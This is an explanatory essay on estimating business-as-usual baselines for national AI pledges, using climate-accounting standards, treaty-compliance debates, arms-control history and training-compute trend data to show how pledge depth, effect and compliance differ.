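# Building a business-as-usual baseline for national pledges on frontier AI

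## Why a pledge needs a baseline

A business-as-usual baseline is an estimate of what a country would have done without a particular pledge. Analysts need one because a state can fully keep a pledge and still change nothing. Suppose a government pledges to spend $500 million over five years on research into the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. It pays on schedule, and outside reviewers confirm every payment, but the finance ministry had included the same $500 million in its spending plan eight months before the pledge. The government has complied in full, but none of the money is additional, because researchers would have received all of it without the pledge.

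A pledge, in this sense, is a commitment that a state sets for itself and lets others review. The baseline is an analyst's estimate of the counterfactual, the course of events without the pledge, which nobody can observe. Climate negotiators and auditors of public spending have worked on this problem for decades. Few people have written about baselines for AI, so most of the methods have to come from those older fields and from the theory of treaties. AI also brings its own difficulties, since private firms make most of the decisions and progress is uneven.

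### Pledge and review

Under pledge and review, states write their own commitments and then examine one another's. The best-known example is the *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 treaty under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Every five years each party files a "nationally determined contribution", which must go further than its last one. Parties report their emissions and progress, technical experts review the reports, and every five years, starting in 2023, all parties together assess their collective progress. A committee of experts promotes compliance, but the treaty forbids it to act punitively. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct (a duty to make a stated effort) from an obligation of result (a duty to bring about a stated outcome). Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* classes the duties to cut emissions as obligations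 of conduct, so a party must file a contribution and pursue measures aimed at achieving it, but is not obliged to achieve it.

The treaty measures progress against a party's previous pledge, so a country whose emissions are falling for reasons unrelated to its pledge can submit a stronger one each time just by following its existing trend. The expert reviewers check whether the party is carrying out its contribution and whether its reporting follows the rules, but the treaty does not require them to estimate what the party would have done without the contribution.

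Governments have made pledges on AI in a much looser way. Summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and later in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, produced joint declarations and, at Seoul, safety commitments from companies. The United Nations then held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that. Nothing in the paper's survey of the year's meetings resembles the Paris Agreement's system of self-set national commitments, a public register and expert review. If states build such a system for AI, they can decide from the start whether reviewers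 should ask what would have happened without the pledge.

### Why a good compliance record proves little

In the early 1990s, several scholars noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even with hardly any threat of punishment. Some concluded that international cooperation needs little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly comply but disputed that conclusion.

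They illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She counts about as many mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals do not improve orchestras. But an orchestra short of rehearsal time can pick easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. She cannot determine the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she controls for the difficulty of the music.

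States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so the treaties that exist tend to be those that are easy to keep. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states would honour any agreement they might sign, or that they sign only undemanding ones, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. If anything, pledge and review makes this selection effect worse, because a state sets the terms of its own pledge, whereas it has to get treaty terms past other negotiators.

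Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement, in principle, as the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that it captures. Since nobody can say what a perfect treaty on a given subject would deliver, their working definition is the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a pledge to reduce something, depth is the baseline level minus the pledged level, and for a pledge to increase something, the subtraction is reversed. A pledge with a depth of zero or less requires nothing beyond what the state would have done anyway.

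The formula still contains a quantity that no one can observe. Where no trustworthy theoretical estimate is available, they propose using either the status quo on the day of signing or a projection of the year-to-year rate of change from before that day. The choice can determine whether a pledge looks like an improvement. For example, a hypothetical government spends $100 million a year on AI safety research, has been raising that figure by half each year, and now pledges to reach $200 million in two years. The pledge would double spending relative to the status quo, but it falls $25 million short of the $225 million that spending would have reached on the earlier trend.

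Downs and colleagues call both estimates crude. They caution that comparisons between policy areas can mislead, because the measure makes cooperation look shallower than it is where states have little to gain from cooperating. They also measure the depth of what a treaty requires, which may differ a good deal from what it achieves.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger. This result comes from a model of two states that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them by the same amount. Under the model's assumptions, a cut of 5 percent holds if each state answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the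 payoffs chosen for the model, but the general result is much less sensitive to them. If nobody punishes defection, states can sustain only shallow agreements. One would therefore expect many shallow pledges under a scheme modelled on Paris, with a committee that is not allowed to punish, and counting kept promises would be least informative there.

### The managerial school

Downs and colleagues called their opponents the "managerial" school, and Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out that school's position carefully in *On Compliance*. They treat a general propensity to comply as a working assumption, useful to people who draft treaties and live under them. They do not claim to have proved it, and they think no statistical test could settle the question. They ask, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions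 of Iran and Kuwait. They give three reasons for finding the assumption plausible. Officials have limited time and do not constantly recalculate every commitment. Long negotiations bring a treaty into line with the interests of those who will carry it out, and sometimes change what governments take their interests to be. Officials also feel bound by law, as other people do.

On this view, most failures to comply are not cheating. Treaty language is vague, some governments lack the staff and money to do what they promised, and large economic changes take time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully met their duty to report consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the data without help, and punishing them would not have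 produced it. National baselines for AI also depend on data that some governments may need help to produce.

Managerial scholars also saw that states can keep a rule without solving the problem. Members of the international whaling convention complied fully with their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes still regard compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness, reasoning that states usually write treaties to change behaviour. The argument about selection gives a reason to doubt that they do.

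The two camps agree on more of the facts than their dispute suggests. Chayes and Chayes say that a state need not join a treaty that goes against its interests, and that negotiators who doubt whether parties can comply will often settle for something looser. They see this as a sensible beginning. The ozone regime started in 1985 with a convention that contained no substantive obligations. In 1987 it adopted a 50 percent cut from 1986 levels by the year 2000, and by June 1990 this had become a complete phase-out by the same date. Downs and colleagues consider the same treaty shallow. They cite economists who concluded that the protocol codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and they point out that most of the reductions came before ratification. Both readings could be right, since the 1987 target may have been shallow and the 1990 phase-out deep. Testing this would require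 a separate baseline for each.

How agreements get deeper is still disputed. Downs and colleagues argue that in trade and European integration, the cases where obligations clearly grew, enforcement grew too. The World Trade Organization's procedures, for example, authorize retaliation automatically unless the members unanimously reject it. Both sides need a baseline, although it does not settle the dispute. Someone who hopes that modest first pledges will lead to serious ones has to measure depth in each round to tell whether that is happening.

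### What an AI pledge is about

Chayes and Chayes observed that many modern treaties formally bind states but are aimed at the conduct of private actors, such as power companies and car drivers. AI is a strong case of this. A frontier model is an AI system at or near the highest current capability, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The few firms that train these models, called frontier developers, are mostly American and Chinese. Computing power is also concentrated. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent.

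Computing power matters because a model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, which developers adjust again and again until the model handles its training material well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the calculations each chip performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. A hypothetical run in which 100,000 chips each sustain 10¹⁵ calculations a second for 100 days would take about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders can often estimate training compute from what they know of a firm's hardware, which makes it a handy measure of scale. It is a less direct measure of what a model can do, because better training methods get more out of the same amount of computation.

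Developers and governments also test finished models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In red-teaming, testers attack a model, for example by trying to coax it into explaining how to make a weapon or to get it to break into a computer system, so that the developer can repair weaknesses before release. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models or research their risks. These include the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the national standards agency, and the British AI Security Institute.

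States can make pledges about all of this, and the pledges fall into four broad kinds, each of which needs a different baseline.

A pledge of restraint sets a limit, such as a ceiling on training compute or a promise that no firm in the country will train a certain class of model without stated safeguards. Its baseline is what the country's developers would have trained otherwise. In a country with no frontier developer and no prospect of one, a ceiling on frontier training has a depth of zero, however strict it sounds. Where there are frontier developers, last year's level and the trend again give different answers, but in the opposite direction from the spending example. Suppose the largest run in a country last year used 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure has been growing fourfold a year, and the government pledges to keep every run below 10²⁷ for two years. The ceiling looks generous because it is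 ten times last year's largest run. But if the trend had continued, the largest run would have reached 1.6 × 10²⁷ in the second year, so the ceiling cuts it by more than a third.

An investment pledge promises money for data centres, research or training people. Its baseline is the spending that governments and private firms had already planned. Governments may well find investment pledges the easiest kind to make. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

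In an institutional pledge, a government promises to create or enlarge a public body, typically a safety institute. The analyst has to find out whether the body already existed, or already had a legal basis and a budget, when the government made the pledge.

Under a testing pledge, models undergo red-teaming or official evaluation before release. The baseline is the testing that developers and institutes already do. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluation before deployment. If the United States pledged in New York next May that the center would test models from these five companies before release, it would be promising what it had already arranged. To have any depth, the pledge would have to add something to those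 agreements, such as more developers or a legal duty to submit models. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers decide whether to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

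## Defining what would have happened anyway

An analyst who has a baseline can compare it with a pledge by subtraction. For a cap, which is a promise to keep some quantity at or below a limit, the depth is the baseline minus the cap. The effect is the baseline minus the outcome, the level the country actually reaches. The compliance margin is the cap minus the outcome, and a negative margin means that the country has broken its pledge. All three subtractions are reversed for a pledge to increase something.

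Suppose a government caps the computing power that developers may use for training at 95 units a year, and they use 90. If they would have used 100 without the cap, its depth (the cut it requires) is 5 and its effect (the cut it causes) is 10. If they would have used 90 anyway, its depth is minus 5 and its effect is zero. The margin between the cap and actual use is 5 in both cases, so a reviewer who checks only compliance will report the same result. A broken pledge can even achieve more than a kept one. If developers would have used 110 units without the cap but use 100 with it, they exceed the limit by 5 and the cap still has an effect of 10.

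| Case | Baseline | Cap | Outcome | Depth | Effect | Compliance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding cap, kept | 100 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Empty cap, kept | 90 | 95 | 90 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Demanding cap, broken | 110 | 95 | 100 | 15 | 10 | −5 |

Effect equals depth plus margin, provided the analyst uses the same baseline throughout. This gives a rough check on the baseline. Firms seldom give up much more than a rule requires, apart from a small buffer against mistakes, so a wide margin is a reason to suspect that the baseline is too high.

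Climate accountants also separate outcomes from effects. A greenhouse-gas inventory is a country's count of its own emissions. The GHG Protocol (2022), a partnership of businesses, governments and campaign groups that writes emissions accounting rules, warns that changes in an inventory do not explain why emissions rose or fell, or what a particular policy did. Its rulebook for national goals, *Mitigation Goal Standard* by Levin, Finnegan and colleagues, gives the example of an imaginary country that promises to cut its 2020 emissions to 20 percent below a 1990 level of 900 million tonnes, which allows it 720 million tonnes. The country emits 730 million, sells credits for 10 million and uses credits for 20 million from abroad, so its accountable total is 720 million and it meets the goal. None of these steps requires an estimate of what the country would have emitted without the goal. The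 GHG Management Institute's *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts* (2026) describes a similar split for companies, with "targets" for a firm's own inventory and separate "contribution goals" for the impact of its interventions.

Whether the baseline comes out at 100 or 90 depends partly on data and partly on choices the analyst makes before collecting any.

### Without what?

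An analyst has to specify what a baseline removes from the world. The Global Carbon Council's *GCC 2.0 Standard for setting baselines below Business-As-Usual (BAU)* (2026), a draft for projects that earn carbon credits, defines business as usual as a plausible reference level "prior to or in the absence of" the project. This definition allows two different comparisons, one with conditions before the project and one with conditions had it never happened. What a country did before its pledge shows what it would have done without the pledge only if nothing else would have changed, and AI changes a great deal within a year.

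An analyst can set a baseline "without" the pledge by removing the pledge alone, the whole agreement it belongs to, or all of the country's AI policy. Suppose a government joins an international agreement, pledges to test AI models and now spends $60 million a year on testing. If it had joined without making the testing pledge, it would have spent $50 million. If there had been no agreement, it would have spent $40 million, because other countries' pledges helped the responsible ministry win funding. With no AI policy, it would have spent only $5 million, through general university grants. The estimated effect is therefore $10 million, $20 million or $55 million a year, depending on what the analyst removes.

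Someone reviewing the single pledge needs the $10 million figure, and someone deciding whether to renew the agreement needs the $20 million figure. A government might be tempted to quote the $55 million figure, but it measures the country's AI policy as a whole, most of which would have happened without the pledge.

A business-as-usual baseline normally includes existing policy. According to Levin and colleagues, climate analysts often use the term for a projection that includes policies already implemented or adopted. Clapp and Prag (2012), in *Projecting Emissions Baselines for National Climate Policy*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, add that a country evaluating a particular policy may use a baseline that leaves out policies business as usual would include. For a new AI pledge, the analyst therefore keeps existing laws, budgets and testing agreements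 with developers in the baseline and removes only the pledge or, when evaluating the wider agreement around it, that agreement.

### The base date

The base date is the day after which new information and new plans no longer enter the baseline. Analysts need one because governments write their pledges into their plans. Without a base date, the baseline would eventually include the pledges, and every pledge would appear to have no effect.

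The day of signing, which Downs and colleagues use for the status quo, is usually too late a date for the baseline because people who see a pledge coming act on it beforehand. A developer that expects a cap on large training runs may hurry to finish one first. Computing use in the year of signing is then unusually high, and the cap looks deeper than it is. Or the developer may cut back early, and the cap looks shallower than it is because part of its effect has already happened.

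Ministries also anticipate pledges. If the finance ministry planned the $500 million eight months before the pledge only because the country's diplomats were already drafting the pledge, the money is additional. An analyst who sets the base date seven months before the pledge will then wrongly class the money as deadweight, the part of an announced result that would have occurred anyway.

Manufacturers may have cut ozone-destroying chemicals early because they expected the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues take the early cuts as a sign that the treaty was shallow, meaning that it required little beyond what would have happened anyway, but the timing would look the same under either explanation. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the economic studies that Downs and colleagues cite.

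The base date should fall before the negotiations begin, and preferably before firms and ministries have good reason to expect them. For a pledge at the United Nations dialogue in New York in May 2027, a base date in early 2027 would be too late, since governments already knew about the meeting in 2026. Regular rounds of pledges make this harder, because states that expect to pledge every five years are always anticipating the next round. An analyst then has to choose a date before the scheme began, or accept a baseline that includes the effects of earlier rounds and measure only what the latest round adds.

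An early base date excludes changes made in anticipation of a pledge, but it also excludes real news. Chile set a goal of emitting 20 percent less in 2020 than a business-as-usual projection from 2007. Its baseline included measures that the government had implemented by December 2006, a cutoff officials chose because 2006 was the last year with an official national inventory. The baseline left out a renewable energy law that Chile approved after 2007, so the law's reductions count towards the goal. If Chile would have passed the law anyway, those reductions are deadweight, even though the government followed its own accounting rules. An analyst can limit this problem by listing the relevant decisions between the base date and the pledge and looking for evidence that the talks influenced each one.

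### Firm, territory or state

AI companies do not keep all their work in one country, so an analyst has to decide whose activity the baseline covers. A firm-based baseline covers companies headquartered in the country, wherever they train their models. A territorial baseline covers all AI activity inside the country's borders, whoever owns it. A state baseline covers only what public bodies spend and do.

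Suppose the only developer based in country A uses 60 units of training compute at home and 40 in a data centre in country B, and no foreign firm trains models in A. The baseline for A's firms is 100, and its territorial baseline is 60. If A caps training within its territory at 80, an analyst who uses the baseline for firms will report a depth of 20. The true depth is minus 20, because the developer could use a third more compute at home before reaching the cap.

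Levin and colleagues require the baseline to cover the same sectors, gases and locations as the goal. They also separate emissions inside a territory from those its activities cause elsewhere, and advise adding up only emissions inside each territory when combining goals. Otherwise, if one country counts the electricity it buys from a neighbour and the neighbour counts the power stations that generate it, both count the same reduction. An AI register that counted training runs by company for some countries and by territory for others would count some runs twice and miss others.

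Baselines that cover different things can easily be mistaken for disagreeing about the future. Clapp and Prag report that several institutions' baselines for Mexico differed by over 60 percent for 2020, partly because of scope, such as which greenhouse gases each institution had modelled.

### Fixed and adjustable baselines

Analysts set a fixed baseline once, but they recalculate an adjustable one by a stated rule when its drivers change. Drivers are the factors that push the projected quantity up or down, such as economic growth or energy prices. Levin and colleagues call the two types "static" and "dynamic" baselines. A government that chooses a dynamic baseline must publish its recalculation policy at the start, including which drivers will trigger a new calculation. It later replaces the forecast values of those drivers with observed values.

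The two rows of the table with a cap of 95 and an outcome of 90 could describe the same country under the two methods. Analysts might expect developers to use 100 units, based on a forecast of chip prices. If a fire at a foreign factory then made chips so expensive that developers would have used only 90 units even without the cap, the cap would still appear to cut use by 10 units against the fixed baseline, although the fire caused the drop. The adjustable baseline would fall to 90, so the cap's measured effect would be zero.

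The US Energy Information Administration publishes a new reference projection every year. Levin and colleagues compared the projections from 2005 to 2014 and found that the expected path of American carbon dioxide emissions changed dramatically from one edition to the next, as the agency updated its drivers and the policies it included. The same emissions could therefore look like a large cut against an early edition and like business as usual against a later one.

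Adjustable baselines better separate a government's effort from luck, but they take more work, and officials cannot know in advance exactly what level they must reach. Fixed baselines are easier to understand and plan around, though a government may inflate the original assumptions to make its goal easier to meet. Levin and colleagues regard baseline goals as the hardest kind to assess and advise governments to consider promising a specific level instead, even one that allows growth. Reviewers can then check compliance without a projection, and analysts can still build a separate baseline to judge how far the pledge goes beyond business as usual.

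A further difficulty for AI is that the drivers must be exogenous, meaning that nothing done to fulfil the pledge affects them. World chip prices are close to exogenous for a small country that buys a few thousand chips, but not for the United States, whose developers buy so many that an American cap on training could lower the price. An analyst who put that lower price into the baseline would overestimate how many chips developers would have bought without the cap, and so exaggerate the cap's effect.

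It makes sense to measure depth against the fixed baseline and effect against the adjustable one, because depth concerns what a state took on with the knowledge available at the time. Effect can then no longer be calculated as depth plus margin, and an analyst who reports both figures should say so.

### Four ways to fill the baseline

The analyst then has to put numbers or descriptions into the baseline. Clapp and Prag distinguish a past level, a simple historical trend and a projection. For AI, it helps to separate projections based on declared plans from those based on outside forecasts, because the two go wrong for different reasons.

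The simplest method is to assume that nothing would have changed. That is reasonable for things that change only when somebody decides to change them. If a country has no safety institute and no plans for one, "no institute" is a good baseline for next year. The assumption is poor for training compute or private investment, which have been growing fast. Even where it fits, the starting year matters. Levin and colleagues advise against choosing a year with unusually high or low emissions, and suggest averaging over several years where the figures fluctuate. Training compute would need the same care if one very large run dominated a country's total.

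An analyst who extrapolates a trend assumes that whatever drove past change will continue at the same pace. Levin and colleagues accept a straight-line extrapolation only where there are justifiable reasons to expect this. The analyst also has to decide what "the same pace" means. Suppose a ministry spent $100 million, $200 million and $300 million in three successive years. Adding another $100 million gives $400 million for the fourth year. Repeating the latest growth rate, 50 percent, gives $450 million. Repeating the average growth rate over the whole period gives about $520 million. A pledge to spend $430 million that year would have depth only under the first method.

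The analyst can also add up declared plans. This assumes that governments and firms will do what they have announced, and nothing significant that they haven't. Levin and colleagues sort policies by how far they have got:

- Implemented policies are in effect, for example because a law is in force or the government has allocated money or staff.
- Adopted policies have an official decision and a clear commitment behind them, but nobody has started to carry them out.
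- Planned policies are still under discussion, with a realistic chance of adoption.

A business-as-usual baseline would include implemented policies that matter. It would include adopted policies only where there is good reason to expect the government to carry them out and enough information to model the result. Planned policies are optional, and analysts must show them separately. Where enforcement is likely to be weak, analysts should discount the expected effect. Under this scheme, an AI safety institute with staff and a budget is implemented, one created by a new statute but not yet funded is adopted, and one that a minister mentioned in a speech is at most planned. A budget may cover the next two or three years while a pledge covers ten, so analysts need another method for the remaining years.

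Collecting forecasts, finally, depends on the forecasters knowing the subject and imagining a world without the pledge. A forecaster who thinks a cap on training is likely will already have lowered her estimate of future training, so using that estimate as a baseline will make the cap look shallow. The analyst has to ask her what she expects if no such pledge exists, and ask before the negotiations become news. Published forecasts rarely specify that condition. Official figures also need care. Levin and colleagues warn that a government's target for economic growth may be an aspiration, and recommend using the more realistic projection.

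### SALT and START

The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), shows how much these choices can matter. It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. According to Downs and colleagues, the United States had none under construction, and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it was building. Judging by construction under way, then, the freeze matched what each side was already going to do. The agreement also let both sides add missiles on submarines and did little to stop them from improving their weapons. A reviewer could have recorded full compliance even though the agreement left the main programmes unchanged.

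The second agreement, SALT II of 1979, looks deep or shallow depending on what one counts. It required significant reductions in launchers or bombers on each side, so an analyst who compared those with the status quo would find real depth. But it also let the number of multiple-warhead missiles grow by 40 percent by 1985 and allowed cruise missiles on bombers. Downs and colleagues calculate that these provisions together let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent.

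If the number of weapons at signing is set to 100, SALT II permitted 150 to 170. Measured against a freeze at signing levels, its depth is minus 50 to minus 70, which makes the treaty look worse than useless. That baseline is misleading because neither side planned to keep its arsenal constant. Downs and colleagues quote the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who found a "remarkable compatibility" between the limits and both sides' projected weapons programmes. If those programmes would have taken the total to about 150 to 170 anyway, the depth is roughly zero. Declared plans give the better baseline here, and they support the judgement that SALT II had little depth without implying that it caused the build-up.

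The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is a harder case. It cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues accept that these cuts were significant against both the status quo and each side's earlier trajectory. But the Soviet Union ceased to exist a few months after signing, so either baseline describes how a political system that no longer existed would have behaved. They liken this to judging NATO's depth by comparing Germany's conduct during and after World War II. They leave open how deep START was.

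It helps to separate a treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires at signing, from its later effect, but this does not supply the missing baseline. START may well have required a great deal of the Soviet Union when it was signed. To estimate its effect over the following decade, one would need to estimate what would have happened if the Soviet Union had collapsed without START. Its successors might have retired many of the missiles anyway for lack of money. A fixed baseline would attribute to the treaty any reductions the collapse caused. An adjustable baseline would need a rule for the disappearance of a state, which hardly anyone would think to write in advance.

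### Spillovers

The approach so far treats each country's baseline in isolation, but one state's pledge changes what other states and firms do. Developers may move training abroad to avoid a cap. Lower demand for chips in one country can make them cheaper in another. A rival government that was racing may slow down once it sees restraint, or speed up to take advantage. A company that changes its testing to satisfy one regulator may find it simpler to test that way everywhere. Climate accountants call the first of these effects leakage, meaning an increase in emissions outside a goal's boundary caused by the effort to reduce them inside it.

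In a simple example, two countries would each use 100 units of training compute if neither made a pledge. Country A caps compute use in its territory at 80, and firms move 15 of the 20 lost units to country B. Use in B would rise to 115, but B has pledged a cap of 110, and its developers use exactly that much. The world total is 190 instead of 200, so the two pledges together reduce compute use by 10 units.

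Suppose each country's analysts measure only their own pledge and take the other's as given. Analysts in A find that developers there used 80 instead of the 100 they would have used without A's pledge, an effect of 20. Analysts in B find that developers there used 110 instead of 115, an effect of 5. Both calculations are correct, but the effects add up to 25, when the true total is 10. Country A has taken credit for computing that moved to B, and B has taken credit for turning some of it away. If both teams instead use a baseline with neither pledge, A's effect is 20 and B's is minus 10, which add up to the correct total. B's government would dislike its figure, since its cap did hold back some of the displaced training.

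Estimating what the whole world would do without the agreement, and then dividing that estimate among territories, avoids the error in the total. It doesn't settle how much credit each country deserves, because that depends on which country's pledge you remove first.

Spillovers also weaken the common evaluation method of comparing a place that has a policy with similar places that do not. The GHG Protocol's standard for policies includes this comparison-group method, but only for assessments after the fact. If country B had made no pledge and an analyst compared A with it, she would subtract A's 80 units from B's 115 and report a reduction of 35. A's pledge actually reduced use by 20 units in A and by 5 worldwide. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which watch each other closely, so it would be hard to find a comparison country unaffected by another country's pledge.

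## Extrapolating training compute

Without a comparison country, an analyst has to project what a country's own developers would have done without the pledge. Training compute is the best place to start because large training runs leave physical traces, a FLOP is the same unit in every country, and developers' use of compute has grown steadily enough to forecast.

The physical traces are buildings full of specialized chips, which can draw as much power as a small city. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, finds them with satellite images and building permits. Its *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Sites that draw about a gigawatt take around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Most sites of that size that will be ready in late 2027 must therefore have been under construction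 by about the end of 2025, so an analyst can look for them.

Compute is also related to what models can do. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to larger scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. The relationship is loose, since OpenAI's GPT-5 apparently used less training compute than the model before it, and capabilities have recently grown faster than they used to.

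### From a list of models to a growth rate

The analyst first decides which models to count. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis fitted trends to several lists of models, using data up to May 2024. It calls a model "notable" if it is highly cited, set a record on a recognized test, has historical importance or is widely used.

| Models on the list | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
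| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | since 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | since 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | since mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

All of these rates come from the same database. The 9.5 rate is high because language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, so it would badly overstate the future growth of models that are already the largest. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as atypical, which raises the growth rate since 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2. Both are Google DeepMind programs for the board game Go, and most of their compute went into simulated games. An analyst who wants a baseline for a cap on the largest runs should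 use a list of the largest models, and should choose it before seeing which list makes the pledge look best.

Next, the analyst estimates the FLOP used to train each model. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, the analyst can calculate this by multiplication. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

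When analysts know only the hardware, they multiply chip time by chip speed. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. Its estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the training compute implies that each chip averaged roughly 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a little over half of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

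The last resort is to infer compute from test scores, by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. Epoch AI checked this method by hiding each known figure in turn and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates, because a line fitted to the raw numbers would depend almost entirely on the last one or two models. If the largest runs in three successive years take 10²⁴, 5 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, their base-10 logarithms are 24.0, 24.7 and 25.4. The logarithms rise by 0.7 a year, and 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5, so compute is growing fivefold a year.

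*Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5 times a year since 2020 for the training compute of the five largest language models at any time, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI puts the 90 percent interval at 4 to 6 times a year. This interval reflects the scatter of past models around the trend line, but not the choice of which models to include or the chance that growth will change.

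Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also tested the method on past models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The test favors the method, because the growth rates came partly from the models they were supposed to predict. With only the models released before GPT-3, the rate would have been 3.2 or 6.9 times a year, depending on the list of models. An analyst in 2020 would then have projected anything from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ for March 2023. That range contains the GPT-4 estimate, but its top is almost nine times its bottom after less than three years of extrapolation.

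### A cap at 10²⁸ FLOP

Suppose the United States pledges that none of its developers will carry out a training run above 10²⁸ FLOP before the end of 2027. The largest published estimate for any run is still Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. From its release on 9 July 2025 to the end of 2027 is 2.48 years. If the largest run grows by a factor *g* each year, the baseline at the deadline is

5 × 10²⁶ × *g*^2.48

If *g* is 5, the multiplier is about 54 and the baseline is 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The cap would then bind, cutting the largest run by almost two thirds.

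The second growth rate comes from chip supply. *Trends in AI* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year. If the largest run kept the same share of the world's chips and lasted as long as before, its compute could grow only about as fast as the chip supply. With *g* at 2.5, the multiplier is 9.7 and the baseline is 4.9 × 10²⁷. Developers could double that and still be under the cap, so the pledge would not constrain them.

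Between these two lies a growth rate at which the baseline exactly equals the cap. Setting the formula equal to 10²⁸ and solving for *g* gives

break-even growth rate = (cap ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ years) = 20^(1 ÷ 2.48) ≈ 3.35

The cap has depth only if the largest run would have grown by more than about 3.35 times a year.

| Growth a year | Basis for the rate | Largest run by end of 2027 (FLOP) | Does the cap bind? |
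|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | No |
| 3.3× | Total AI chip capacity, since 2022 | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | No, by 3 percent |
| 4× | Low end of interval for training compute | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | Yes |
| 4.3× | From GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | Yes |
| 5× | Central estimate for training compute | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | Yes |
| 6× | High end of interval | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | Yes |

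The break-even rate lets people who disagree about the baseline argue about one number. It also shows how much small choices matter. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and that rate puts the baseline just below the cap. An analyst who kept the two AlphaGo systems in the 2024 data would also get 3.3, and would conclude that the pledge requires no reduction from business as usual.

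The starting value matters as much as the growth rate. Epoch AI says it based its Grok 4 figures largely on often vague public statements from xAI. If the run used half the estimated compute, the break-even rate rises to 4.4. If it used twice the estimate, the rate falls to about 2.5, and even growth in line with chip sales would bring the largest run to the cap.

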